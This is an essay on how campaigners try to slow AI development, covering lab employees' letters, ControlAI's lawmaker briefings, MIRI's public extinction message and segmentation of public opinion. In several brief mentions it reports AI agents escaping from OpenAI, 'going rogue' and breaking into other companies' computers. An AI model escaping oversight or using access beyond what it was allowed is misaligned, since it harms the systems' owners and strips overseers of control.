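The letter's wording had to suit people who disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks the world is in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to survive, while another OpenAI signatory said they were not in favour of stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger. It opens by saying that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", which he found a strange way to describe a technology that some experts think has a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was weak but thought a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right, but the milder wording leaves readers unsure how much danger any given signatory believes in.

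### What followed the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, which asked the government to organise a way of slowing down. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws responded to recent cases of models going rogue with a letter calling on the frontier labs themselves to work together to pace development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Later that month the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

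The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, asking for the US government to have the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain. He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Anthropic would meanwhile delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

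Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little without being forced to. Amodei still measured the delay against his competitors, calling it "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier, and its shares rose more than 10% on the day it announced the delay, though they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

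It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. OpenAI's escaped agents had alarmed legislators and executives before the letter came out, and the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. The letter probably made it easier for company heads to talk about slowing down, because so many of their senior staff had asked for the option.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

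Unlike lab staff, many legislators have not heard the arguments. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, says that most legislators have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. It has been briefing them since November 2024. MIRI has also turned towards policymakers, and is particularly interested in advisers who have worked on national security.

ControlAI's staff begin by messaging a politician, usually one they have never met. If the politician agrees to meet, one or two staff members explain the extinction risk, in person or online, and ask the politician to support a public statement. They post supporters' names and photographs on the campaign's website, where other politicians can see that colleagues from several parties have signed. Later they return with more specific proposals.

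García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first phase, in which she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were from the House of Commons and about as many were from the House of Lords. The rest were from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She also held eight separate meetings with parliamentary staff only.

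By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The statement claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125.

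That is about three signatures for every four meetings, which is impressive for a small organisation that relied mostly on cold outreach. But politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are presumably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and the campaign had signed up only about 7% of the 650 members of the Commons. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which by one estimate brought in between five and ten of the signatures.

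Politicians who signed the statement asked only for binding regulation, not a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the organisation's staff began to make the case for a ban as the politicians came to understand the issue. Some supporters now favour one publicly.

The campaign did get the subject onto the parliamentary agenda. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. A cross-party group in the Commons also proposed an amendment that would have recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security.

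The campaign has produced a bill but no law. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which the government does not sponsor. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. When more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules in December 2025, the government maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

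### Unequal access

One objection to this approach is that AI companies have better access to decision-makers than their critics do, so a campaign that depends on private conversations competes where its opponents are strongest. By one count, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, outnumbering everyone else by almost nine to one.

ControlAI reached well over 100 parliamentarians and briefed the Prime Minister's office without money to offer or a product to sell. But one reader of its account argued that if a few strangers can win politicians over with a frightening briefing, lobbyists who can promise jobs and investment should be able to win over more. Most of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament are not ministers, and in Britain ministers largely decide which bills get enough time to pass.

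Advocates could try to reach governments through AI companies by persuading the people who run them. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. A warning from people building the technology is hard to dismiss as ignorance, but the speakers also choose which remedies to recommend. AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. The Council does not have to act on a briefing, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

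One well-placed opponent can make a bill much harder to pass in the American Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The Democrats will have 56 senators, so even if they all voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass and eleven to survive a veto. If advocates persuaded Trump to support the bill, they would not need the extra seven Republicans, but AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

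## The case for telling the whole public that AI could end humanity

Briefing politicians in private can win their sympathy, but it does not show them that voters care. Some advocates therefore want to tell the whole public plainly that AI could end humanity. They think most people can understand the danger once someone explains it, and that governments will accept the sacrifices needed to stop AI only if they believe everyone will die otherwise.

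Few advocates tried to reach a mass audience with this message before 2023. MIRI had mostly aimed its outreach at technical people who might work on alignment. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Millions of people had now talked to a machine that answered fluently, so warnings about smarter-than-human AI sounded less remote.

### Three public appeals in 2023

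In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

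The letter was formally addressed to the labs, but much of it seems meant for everyone else. It asked whether "we" should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all the jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and insisted that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but Sam Altman did not. According to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), he thought the letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed.

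No lab paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute claimed to have started the global conversation about AI risk. It pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter may have helped, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that European lawmakers were already negotiating their rules when it came out.

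Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computer clusters and track the sale of every advanced chip. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he thought the participating countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

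He was writing for people outside the industry. His friends kept telling him that these people were more open to stopping than he had assumed. He found their reaction saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to get the industry to take him seriously, and he thought they therefore deserved to know what stopping would take.

Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied in an addendum that he meant a conventional attack on the data centre, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said he had spelled out the use of force so that people could judge whether the treaty was worth it. His explanation is clear enough, but most people who heard about the airstrikes probably never saw it.

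A member of the Effective Altruism Forum showed Yudkowsky's article to four friends outside the movement who did not work on AI. In the forum discussion, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, she reported that one friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought the experts' fears were reason enough to slow down drastically. Another found the article overwrought and its argument incomplete, but still wanted safeguards. Four friends are too few to prove much, but these two accepted a milder conclusion than Yudkowsky's, which suggests that readers can moderate a message for themselves.

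More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, released in May 2023 (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Besides company heads, the signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia and professors from Chinese universities.

Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the *Statement on AI Risk* short because a longer one could bury the main point and give people small details to object to. The statement was written partly for other experts. In the introduction, the center said people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to know how many others shared these concerns.

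Meyer suspected that company heads liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. The linguist Emily Bender objected that it drew attention away from harms companies were already causing. Yudkowsky alone had made the largest demand of the three, while the statement with the most eminent backers did not ask for any particular policy. Advocates will find it much harder to collect signatures for a worldwide halt than for making AI risk a priority.

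### Why MIRI turned from research to communications

MIRI spent most of its existence trying to work out how to make a smarter-than-human AI safe. It began a new research programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this had "largely failed". The staff spent the next two years looking for a better plan. By 2023 they had concluded that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time. In a poll of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was nine years until human-level AI.

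They had also become more hopeful about politics. The public reacted better than they expected to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky and to his TIME article, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, and senators and their staff took notes.

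MIRI therefore announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Its staff thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan they knew of. They did not want a permanent halt, and said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built such systems.

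They also made a smaller request, which was for governments to build an "off switch". This meant setting up the laws and technical controls they would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. A politician who doubts that AI will kill everyone could still support this as a precaution.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI was better at research than at communications, and that the debate most lacked technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at the labs. She expected more from the labs' decision-makers than from regulation over the next one to three years. Some later events support her view, as lab employees and company heads were behind many of the most prominent calls for a slowdown in 2026. But by then MIRI and others had been warning the public for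 three years, which may have made it easier for the companies to speak.

### Whom MIRI wants to reach

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy mainly targets policymakers and their staff. But reaching them one by one is expensive, and some lack the background to check MIRI's claims, so they turn to advisers. MIRI hoped to persuade a subset of these advisers who think clearly and carefully about risk, particularly those with experience in national security. It did not expect to convince a large majority of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think it had to.

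MIRI did not explain why it singled out national security. Presumably people in that field are used to planning for disasters that have never happened and to dealing with treaties that governments have to verify and enforce. They may also be used to treating a new technology as something their country must get first, which would make it harder to persuade them to support a worldwide halt.

The general public matters in MIRI's plan because elected politicians want to please their constituents. MIRI thought public discussion would help even an unpopular measure, since politicians would no longer find it unthinkable. It planned to give policymakers, advisers and the public much the same introductory material. This was a big change from the future shock levels of 1999, under which an advocate would have kept the most extreme ideas away from politicians.

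MIRI also kept talking to deeply technical people, whom it regarded as its most committed supporters and the only audience able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

MIRI's communications team distinguished lasting "rock" content, such as books and websites, from "wave" content that follows the news. Someone might hear a MIRI speaker on a talk show, look up the website or read a book, then follow MIRI on social media and keep seeing reminders. The team decided to start with rock content, because attracting curious people achieves little if they have nothing to read next. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online supplement. It left protests and grassroots campaigning to other groups.

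### The argument for stating the real reason

MIRI's case for the plain extinction message can be set out in five steps.

1. If anyone builds superintelligence before people know how to align it, it will very probably kill everyone, and alignment research is too slow to prevent this.
2. Only a worldwide halt to frontier AI development would be enough.
3. A halt is a very large demand. Governments would have to give up economic and military advantages, and be ready to enforce the ban on countries that never agreed to it.
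4. Politicians will accept those costs only if they understand that carrying on would kill them and their children.
5. Advocates therefore have to tell them so.

Suppose a campaigner who fears extinction tells a senator only that AI could put millions of people out of work. The senator believes this and proposes retraining schemes and a tax on automation. Both are sensible answers to the problem the campaigner described, but neither would stop a company from training a superintelligence. If the campaigner then asks for a worldwide halt, the senator may reasonably wonder how job losses could justify it.

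MIRI also worried about how legislators bargain, each giving up a little to get something else. A halved tax on automation still raises some money, but if legislators exempt their own armed forces from a halt on AI development, those forces could still build the system that kills everyone. MIRI thought politicians would resist such compromises only if they understood what the law was for.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares extended this argument to how people speak, urging even those who work in AI policy to say what they believe, loudly and often. Listeners pick up on social cues, he argued, so an advocate who seems ashamed of the concern teaches them to treat it as shameful. One reader doubted that this effect was big, and didn't know anyone who held back with elected officials for lack of courage.

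The argument depends heavily on its first step. A critic in the comments on MIRI's strategy put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, even without a global pause. He complained that MIRI relied on analogies and rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe, and thought it premature to shut down a field on that basis. Another commenter replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing next month's weather, but someone else pointed out that those scientists also predict the climate in 2040 and 2070. The critic's argument is stronger. A cautious security adviser would find MIRI much easier to trust if some of its intermediate predictions had come true.

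Honest advocates will also give different messages, because they disagree about the risk. Someone who puts it at 10% can say so and argue that no company should be allowed to take such a chance with everyone's lives, but cannot honestly tell a voter that AI will kill everyone. So a movement that took Soares's advice would sound less united than MIRI does, and some of its members would ask for less than a worldwide halt.

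### MIRI's reply on credibility

Several people told MIRI's communications manager that the institute should be more diplomatic, stay within the range of ideas that politicians consider respectable, and not waste its credibility on sounding strange. Similarly, a commenter on the TIME article did not think Yudkowsky's proposal would work and expected it to alienate people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world.

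MIRI replied that it had considered the diplomatic approach and rejected it. Many other organisations already took that approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public, so MIRI thought somebody needed to state the stronger view openly. It also thought that audiences were tired of ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, it believed that cautious language could never win measures as drastic as those it wanted.

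MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings for a while. It expected to keep a reputation for straight talking, which would be worth more later. It also admitted it was new to this work and very likely making some mistakes.

*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that MIRI and its more moderate critics both say what they believe, and that each side also thinks its own message is better public relations. That belief is convenient for both sides. Researchers have since run experiments on the extinction message, but MIRI chose its tone without them, and said in its strategy that the effect of its interviews and articles was hard to measure.

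The reply addresses the risk to MIRI's own reputation better than the risk to everyone else's. In the 2010 argument over public relations, Jonah S. warned that one person's outlandish claims could discredit the whole subject of existential risk. This is less of a danger now because, as another commenter on the TIME article argued, so many well-known people have spoken about AI risk that the public is unlikely to judge them all by Yudkowsky.

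MIRI could also lose credibility if AI systems started to look safer. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update worried that if the institute kept telling people alignment was hard, and the field then seemed to make progress, nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader replied that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. That is fair if the progress is real, but the first commenter was also thinking of progress that only looks real, which most of the public could not distinguish from real progress.

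### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The short book that MIRI had planned came out in September 2025. Soares described it in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* as about 60,000 words long and aimed at a broad audience. He and Yudkowsky put their conclusion in the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so even someone who only walks past the book in a shop sees it. They moved the more difficult arguments to the online supplement.

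Yudkowsky and Soares' book became a New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian named it among the best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. Its website lists coverage by the BBC, by AARP, which represents older Americans, and by Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. Few people follow all three. But a nonfiction book can become a bestseller with too few buyers to matter much in a national election, and people who buy a book about AI killing everyone are probably already worried.

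The book also drew criticism. Clara Collier wrote in the magazine *Asterisk* that it was more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent. This is a particular problem for MIRI's strategy, because a reader who hears a drastic demand will want to see every step of the reasoning.

The book may have had more effect on politicians than on the public. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said it had a valuable impact on their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier. MIRI was asking for donations when it reported this, but it also acknowledged that it did not know how much would lead to action. By then, its researchers had drafted an example of an international agreement to halt superintelligence development, and Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons (MIRI, 2025).

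Donors eventually supported MIRI's new focus on communications. At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund this work. A year later it missed its $6 million fundraising target. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Moskovitz's gift alone would cover nearly two years of spending at MIRI's 2024 rate.

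### The superintelligence statement and PauseAI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The institute's 2023 letter had asked companies to wait six months, without making public support a condition.

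The Future of Life Institute gathered signatories who agreed on little else. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. A conservative voter who distrusts scientists might listen to Bannon, and neither party could easily dismiss the statement as the other's idea. More than 134,000 people had signed by August 2026, according to a count on the institute's website.

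The statement complicates MIRI's argument, because its signatories could support a ban, which is a very large demand, without agreeing on why. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reproduces its introduction, which lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and, last, human extinction. MIRI could fairly answer that signing a statement requires no sacrifice. If a government had to close data centres or confront another country, someone who had signed to protect jobs might settle for a law that did only that.

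PauseAI seeks volunteers from any walk of life to write to politicians, hand out leaflets and demonstrate, work that MIRI had decided not to do. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in 2023 to campaign for an international treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its case centres on extinction, though it also warns of other harms. So far its protests have been small compared with local opposition to data centres.

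Campaigners keep looking for new ways to reach people who would never read a policy paper. A documentary by Daniel Roher, which played at the Sundance and SXSW festivals in 2026, follows him as he investigates AI risk while preparing for the birth of a child. He interviews Yudkowsky, among others, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*. MIRI has also given away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

By the autumn of 2026, MIRI thought that the global conversation it wanted had begun. It pointed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. MIRI caused none of these directly. Years of blunt warnings may have helped people make sense of these events, but it is hard to tell how many would have become alarmed anyway once AI agents started breaking into other companies'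 computers.

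## The case for mobilising particular groups around nearer harms

Some campaigners share MIRI's fear of extinction but doubt that most people will ever act on it, or that there is a single public to address. They would start with groups that already vote, protest and sign petitions, and talk to each about harms its members notice now, such as a shrinking job market or a child who confides in a chatbot.

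Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, set out this view with three colleagues in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in November 2025. They agreed with the writer Anton Leicht that campaigners should not build a popular movement focused narrowly on AI safety. But they thought politicians would not take on the technology industry without public pressure, so they proposed a broader movement, starting with jobs and children.

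People rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, yet many expect it to make their other problems worse. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people, found that 57% were concerned about AI causing mass unemployment and 60% about it replacing human relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that most people see AI as part of a wider trend making life more pressured and less stable. People on lower incomes worry more about AI. A warehouse worker may feel strongly about losing her job to a machine even if she has no opinion on superintelligence.

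### Three barriers to the extinction message

Trippenbach and colleagues think that three features of human psychology make people ignore warnings of extinction.

First, people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, often by playing down or rejecting what they have just heard. The evidence comes from other fields, including studies of how cancer patients talk about dying and how consumers respond to advertising. If the theory applies to messages about AI, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention, but most would then dismiss it.

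People also underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square and twice as many for each square after that, without realising that he will owe more than nine quintillion grains for the last square alone. Experiments since the 1970s have found that even highly educated people who know about this mistake still make it. An AI that keeps improving itself could speed up in a similar way, so people who imagine steady progress will think there is plenty of time.

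The third barrier is that an AI takeover is unlike anything in most people's lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people know about AI takeovers only from films such as *The Terminator*, which may lead them to treat the idea as entertainment.

The paper states that it infers all this from research on other subjects and has no direct experiments on AI. Some of these inferences are weaker than others. The research on personal reference is largely about memory, and a person can remember a warning without acting on it. Poor intuition for exponential growth could explain why people feel no urgency, but it would also weaken a warning that AI will soon take their jobs.

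Avoidance of death seems the least convincing of the three, because the story that engaged the public most was about a death. In August 2025 the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Search figures are volatile, as the paper acknowledges, but people evidently did not avoid this story.

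*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that made the issue more prominent, poses a similar problem for the paper. The paper's explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. This explanation supports the point about personal reference, but the film also vividly reminded viewers that they could die, and they still paid attention.

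If the main obstacle is that people have nothing to compare a takeover with, a real incident could help. The research firm Engagious tested this almost by accident in late July 2026, when it played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify fears of catastrophe. The liberals found this fairly convincing, but the conservatives did not.

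In August the firm replaced those names with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and the group as a whole no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering. Engagious had rewritten other parts of the script too, so the story may not explain the whole change. But the change suggests that the third barrier is lower than when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote about it.

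### How the Seismic Foundation found its audiences

In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For fifteen of the questions, respondents placed themselves on a scale between two opposing statements. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains how the analysts turned those answers into segments.

They began by putting every question on the same scale. From each answer *x* they subtracted the question's average, μ, and divided the result by its standard deviation, σ, a measure of how widely answers vary:

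z = (x − μ) / σ

A score of 0 is therefore the average answer, and 1 is one standard deviation from that average towards one of the two statements. The analysts then weighted the scores so that each sample matched its country's population and all five countries counted equally.

People who agree with one gloomy statement about AI and the economy often agree with another. Principal component analysis uses such patterns to combine the fifteen answers into new, uncorrelated scores called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between people as a single score can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. The first three captured 49% of the variation, so a three-dimensional chart of the segments leaves out about half of it.

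The analysts next fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds of people, each dense in the middle and thinner towards the edge:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(x | μ₂, Σ₂) + … + πₖN(x | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here *x* is a person's set of component scores, and p(x) is how common that set is under the model. Each π is one cloud's share of the population, and N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ and spread Σ. A computer adjusts the shares, centres and spreads to make the real answers as likely as possible under the model.

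More clouds generally fit the data better, but with enough of them the model starts to describe accidents of the sample. To decide where to stop, the analysts used the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = −2 log L + m log n

L measures how well the model fits, m is the number of quantities it has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, so an extra segment is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity. The analysts chose twenty segments on this basis.

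The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each segment, and the analysts assigned everyone to their most likely segment. Someone with a 40% chance of being in one segment and a 35% chance of being in another therefore counts only as a member of the first. With 20 segments and about 10,000 people, the average segment also has only 500 people, or about 100 per country, which is a small sample to base a national campaign on.

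The foundation picked five of the twenty segments because their members either worried more about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely than average to take civic action. The table describes all five. Its descriptions of the last three should be read with some caution because they rely on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *One of the most comprehensive public opinion studies to date*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the foundation's report.

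| Segment | Who they are and what worries them |
|---|---|
| Tech-Positive Urbanites | Keen users of AI, mostly in mid-level office or technical jobs, who fear that it could replace them |
| World Guardians (at first called Globalist Guardians) | More affluent, slightly older and socially progressive; they worry more about society and future generations than about their own jobs |
| Anxious Alarmists | Sceptical people who see AI as another symptom of a system in decline |
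| Diverse Dreamers | Hopeful but cautious people who care about children's safety, identity and inclusion |
| Stressed Strivers | People overwhelmed by daily life, vulnerable to losing their jobs and unsure what to believe |

Trippenbach and colleagues favour the first two groups, which they estimate at 20.2 million and 31.2 million people across the five countries. Both groups tend to vote and know a fair amount about AI. Tech-Positive Urbanites also protest much more often than others in their countries, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost all of their job. World Guardians sign petitions, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

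The paper says that poorer people worry most about AI, yet it recommends two fairly well-off groups. That choice makes sense for a campaigner who needs signatures soon, but it leaves out many of the people with the strongest grievances. People who have protested about other things also won't necessarily protest about AI.

World Guardians may not need a message about near harms. They already think about existential risk alongside other threats to society, and 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare. A campaigner could probably talk to them about losing control of AI without much preparation.

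Other researchers have divided the public differently. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* finds six mindsets among 2,911 British adults, and Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* finds five tribes among Californians. These studies covered different places and asked different questions, so they need not agree. Still, campaigners should treat any set of segments as a planning aid, since another reasonable survey could have produced a different set.

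### An AI counterpart to Climate Outreach

The Seismic Foundation looked for the people easiest to mobilise. Climate Outreach, a British charity that some communicators want AI campaigners to copy, advises on how to talk to everyone, including people who don't care much about the climate.

The seven segments in Britain Talks Climate & Nature come from the research group More in Common, which sorts people without using their age, income or education. Peet (2025), in *Your Britain Talks Climate & Nature questions answered*, argues that this is useful. Overall, 64% of people in Britain worry about climate change, but only 37% of the segment called Traditional Conservatives do, and the differences between segments are larger than those between age groups.

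The charity then writes separate advice for each segment. It suggests celebrating what communities already do, such as planting trees, when talking to the Incrementalist Left, who make up 21% of the population. Dissenting Disruptors, another 20%, don't trust leaders to consider ordinary people, so the charity recommends letting people who feel the effects of climate change speak for themselves.

Climate Outreach also prepares messengers. It has worked with the Women's Institute, a large British women's organisation, whose climate ambassadors learned to discuss climate change with others. In Alberta it brought oil sands workers together with environmentalists, indigenous people and people of faith. It offers its toolkit for free, and it briefed most of the major parties before the 2024 UK general election.

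The communications practitioner who proposed an AI counterpart would begin cheaply, by asking the seven existing segments about AI. The new body would then publish the results for anyone to use, and would train the messengers each segment trusts. The practitioner expects opinion in the targeted segments to move modestly, by a few percentage points to the low double digits.

Some of the charity's lessons may not carry over. It recommends hopeful messages, and Peet reports that support for a council's net zero targets rose from 50% to 64% when the question mentioned benefits such as cleaner air and warmer homes. A campaign about lost jobs and endangered children offers less hope. The charity can also brief rival parties because they accept it as neutral, and an organisation funded by AI safety campaigners might find that harder.

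### Approaches to conservatives, religious groups, parents and unions

Campaigners are already organising without such a body. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans, not knowing beforehand who else would attend. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which draws on a report by The Verge, says the Future of Life Institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. The institute had included technology executives in a similar conference in 2017, and one of its directors said that corporate influence had dominated such discussions.

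The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published that March. Besides the teachers' and performers' unions, its supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the main American union federation), the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The declaration's 34 principles range from keeping humans in charge to holding companies accountable, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. More than 50 organisations have also formed the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which plans campaigns around messages that move people "from concern to action".

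The institute tried to reach parents and workers directly with $8 million of advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Combs (2026) describes two of the advertisements in *'Protect what's human'*. One asks whether children will grow up with the friends and teachers who shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise them. The other says that "our hands built America". Megan Garcia, who sued two technology companies after her son talked at length to a chatbot and then killed himself, endorsed the campaign. She has spoken to Congress and met the Pope. Many parents will probably listen to her more readily than to an AI researcher.

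Conservatives have organised a campaign of their own. Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026) reports that the Alliance for a Better Future, launched in March 2026, planned to spend at least $10 million that year on protecting children from AI. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, and its launch video showed bereaved parents testifying to Congress. Its pollsters found that 77% of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. Few candidates would say they want no restrictions, so the figure probably exaggerates how much the issue would affect a real election.

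Signing up an organisation's leaders is easier than getting its members to act, but unions may have an advantage. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A union can turn that worry into a demand on employers. Hollywood unions did this in 2023, when writers and actors went on strike partly to stop studios from using AI scripts and digital copies of performers.

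Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cited those strikes in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. It argued that a movement needs shared grievances, an event that triggers wider anger, leaders with a compelling story, money and other resources, and a political system open to change. At the time, it saw scattered grievances and no triggering event.

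Campaigners now have more of the conditions Social Change Lab listed. The suicides and the escaped agents were trigger events, and the advertising budgets are substantial. The political opening is harder to judge, since the White House has tried at least twice to block state bills on child safety, and the industry's supporters have a $100 million political fund. Waging Nonviolence also notes that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, which is a good reason to organise parents and workers before the next incident.

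### Hidden motives, weak laws and party politics

A parent who joins a campaign for safer chatbots may feel used on learning that its organisers mainly fear a machine takeover. Soares would add that if campaigners avoid talking about takeover, they teach people to be embarrassed by it. The best reply is that campaigners can start with nearer harms and still say openly what else worries them. In the sequence that Engagious recommends, the speaker begins with jobs, children and data centres, then describes the escaped agents, then explains that AI could threaten humanity on its own, and only then proposes rules. This approach appealed to both conservatives and liberals.

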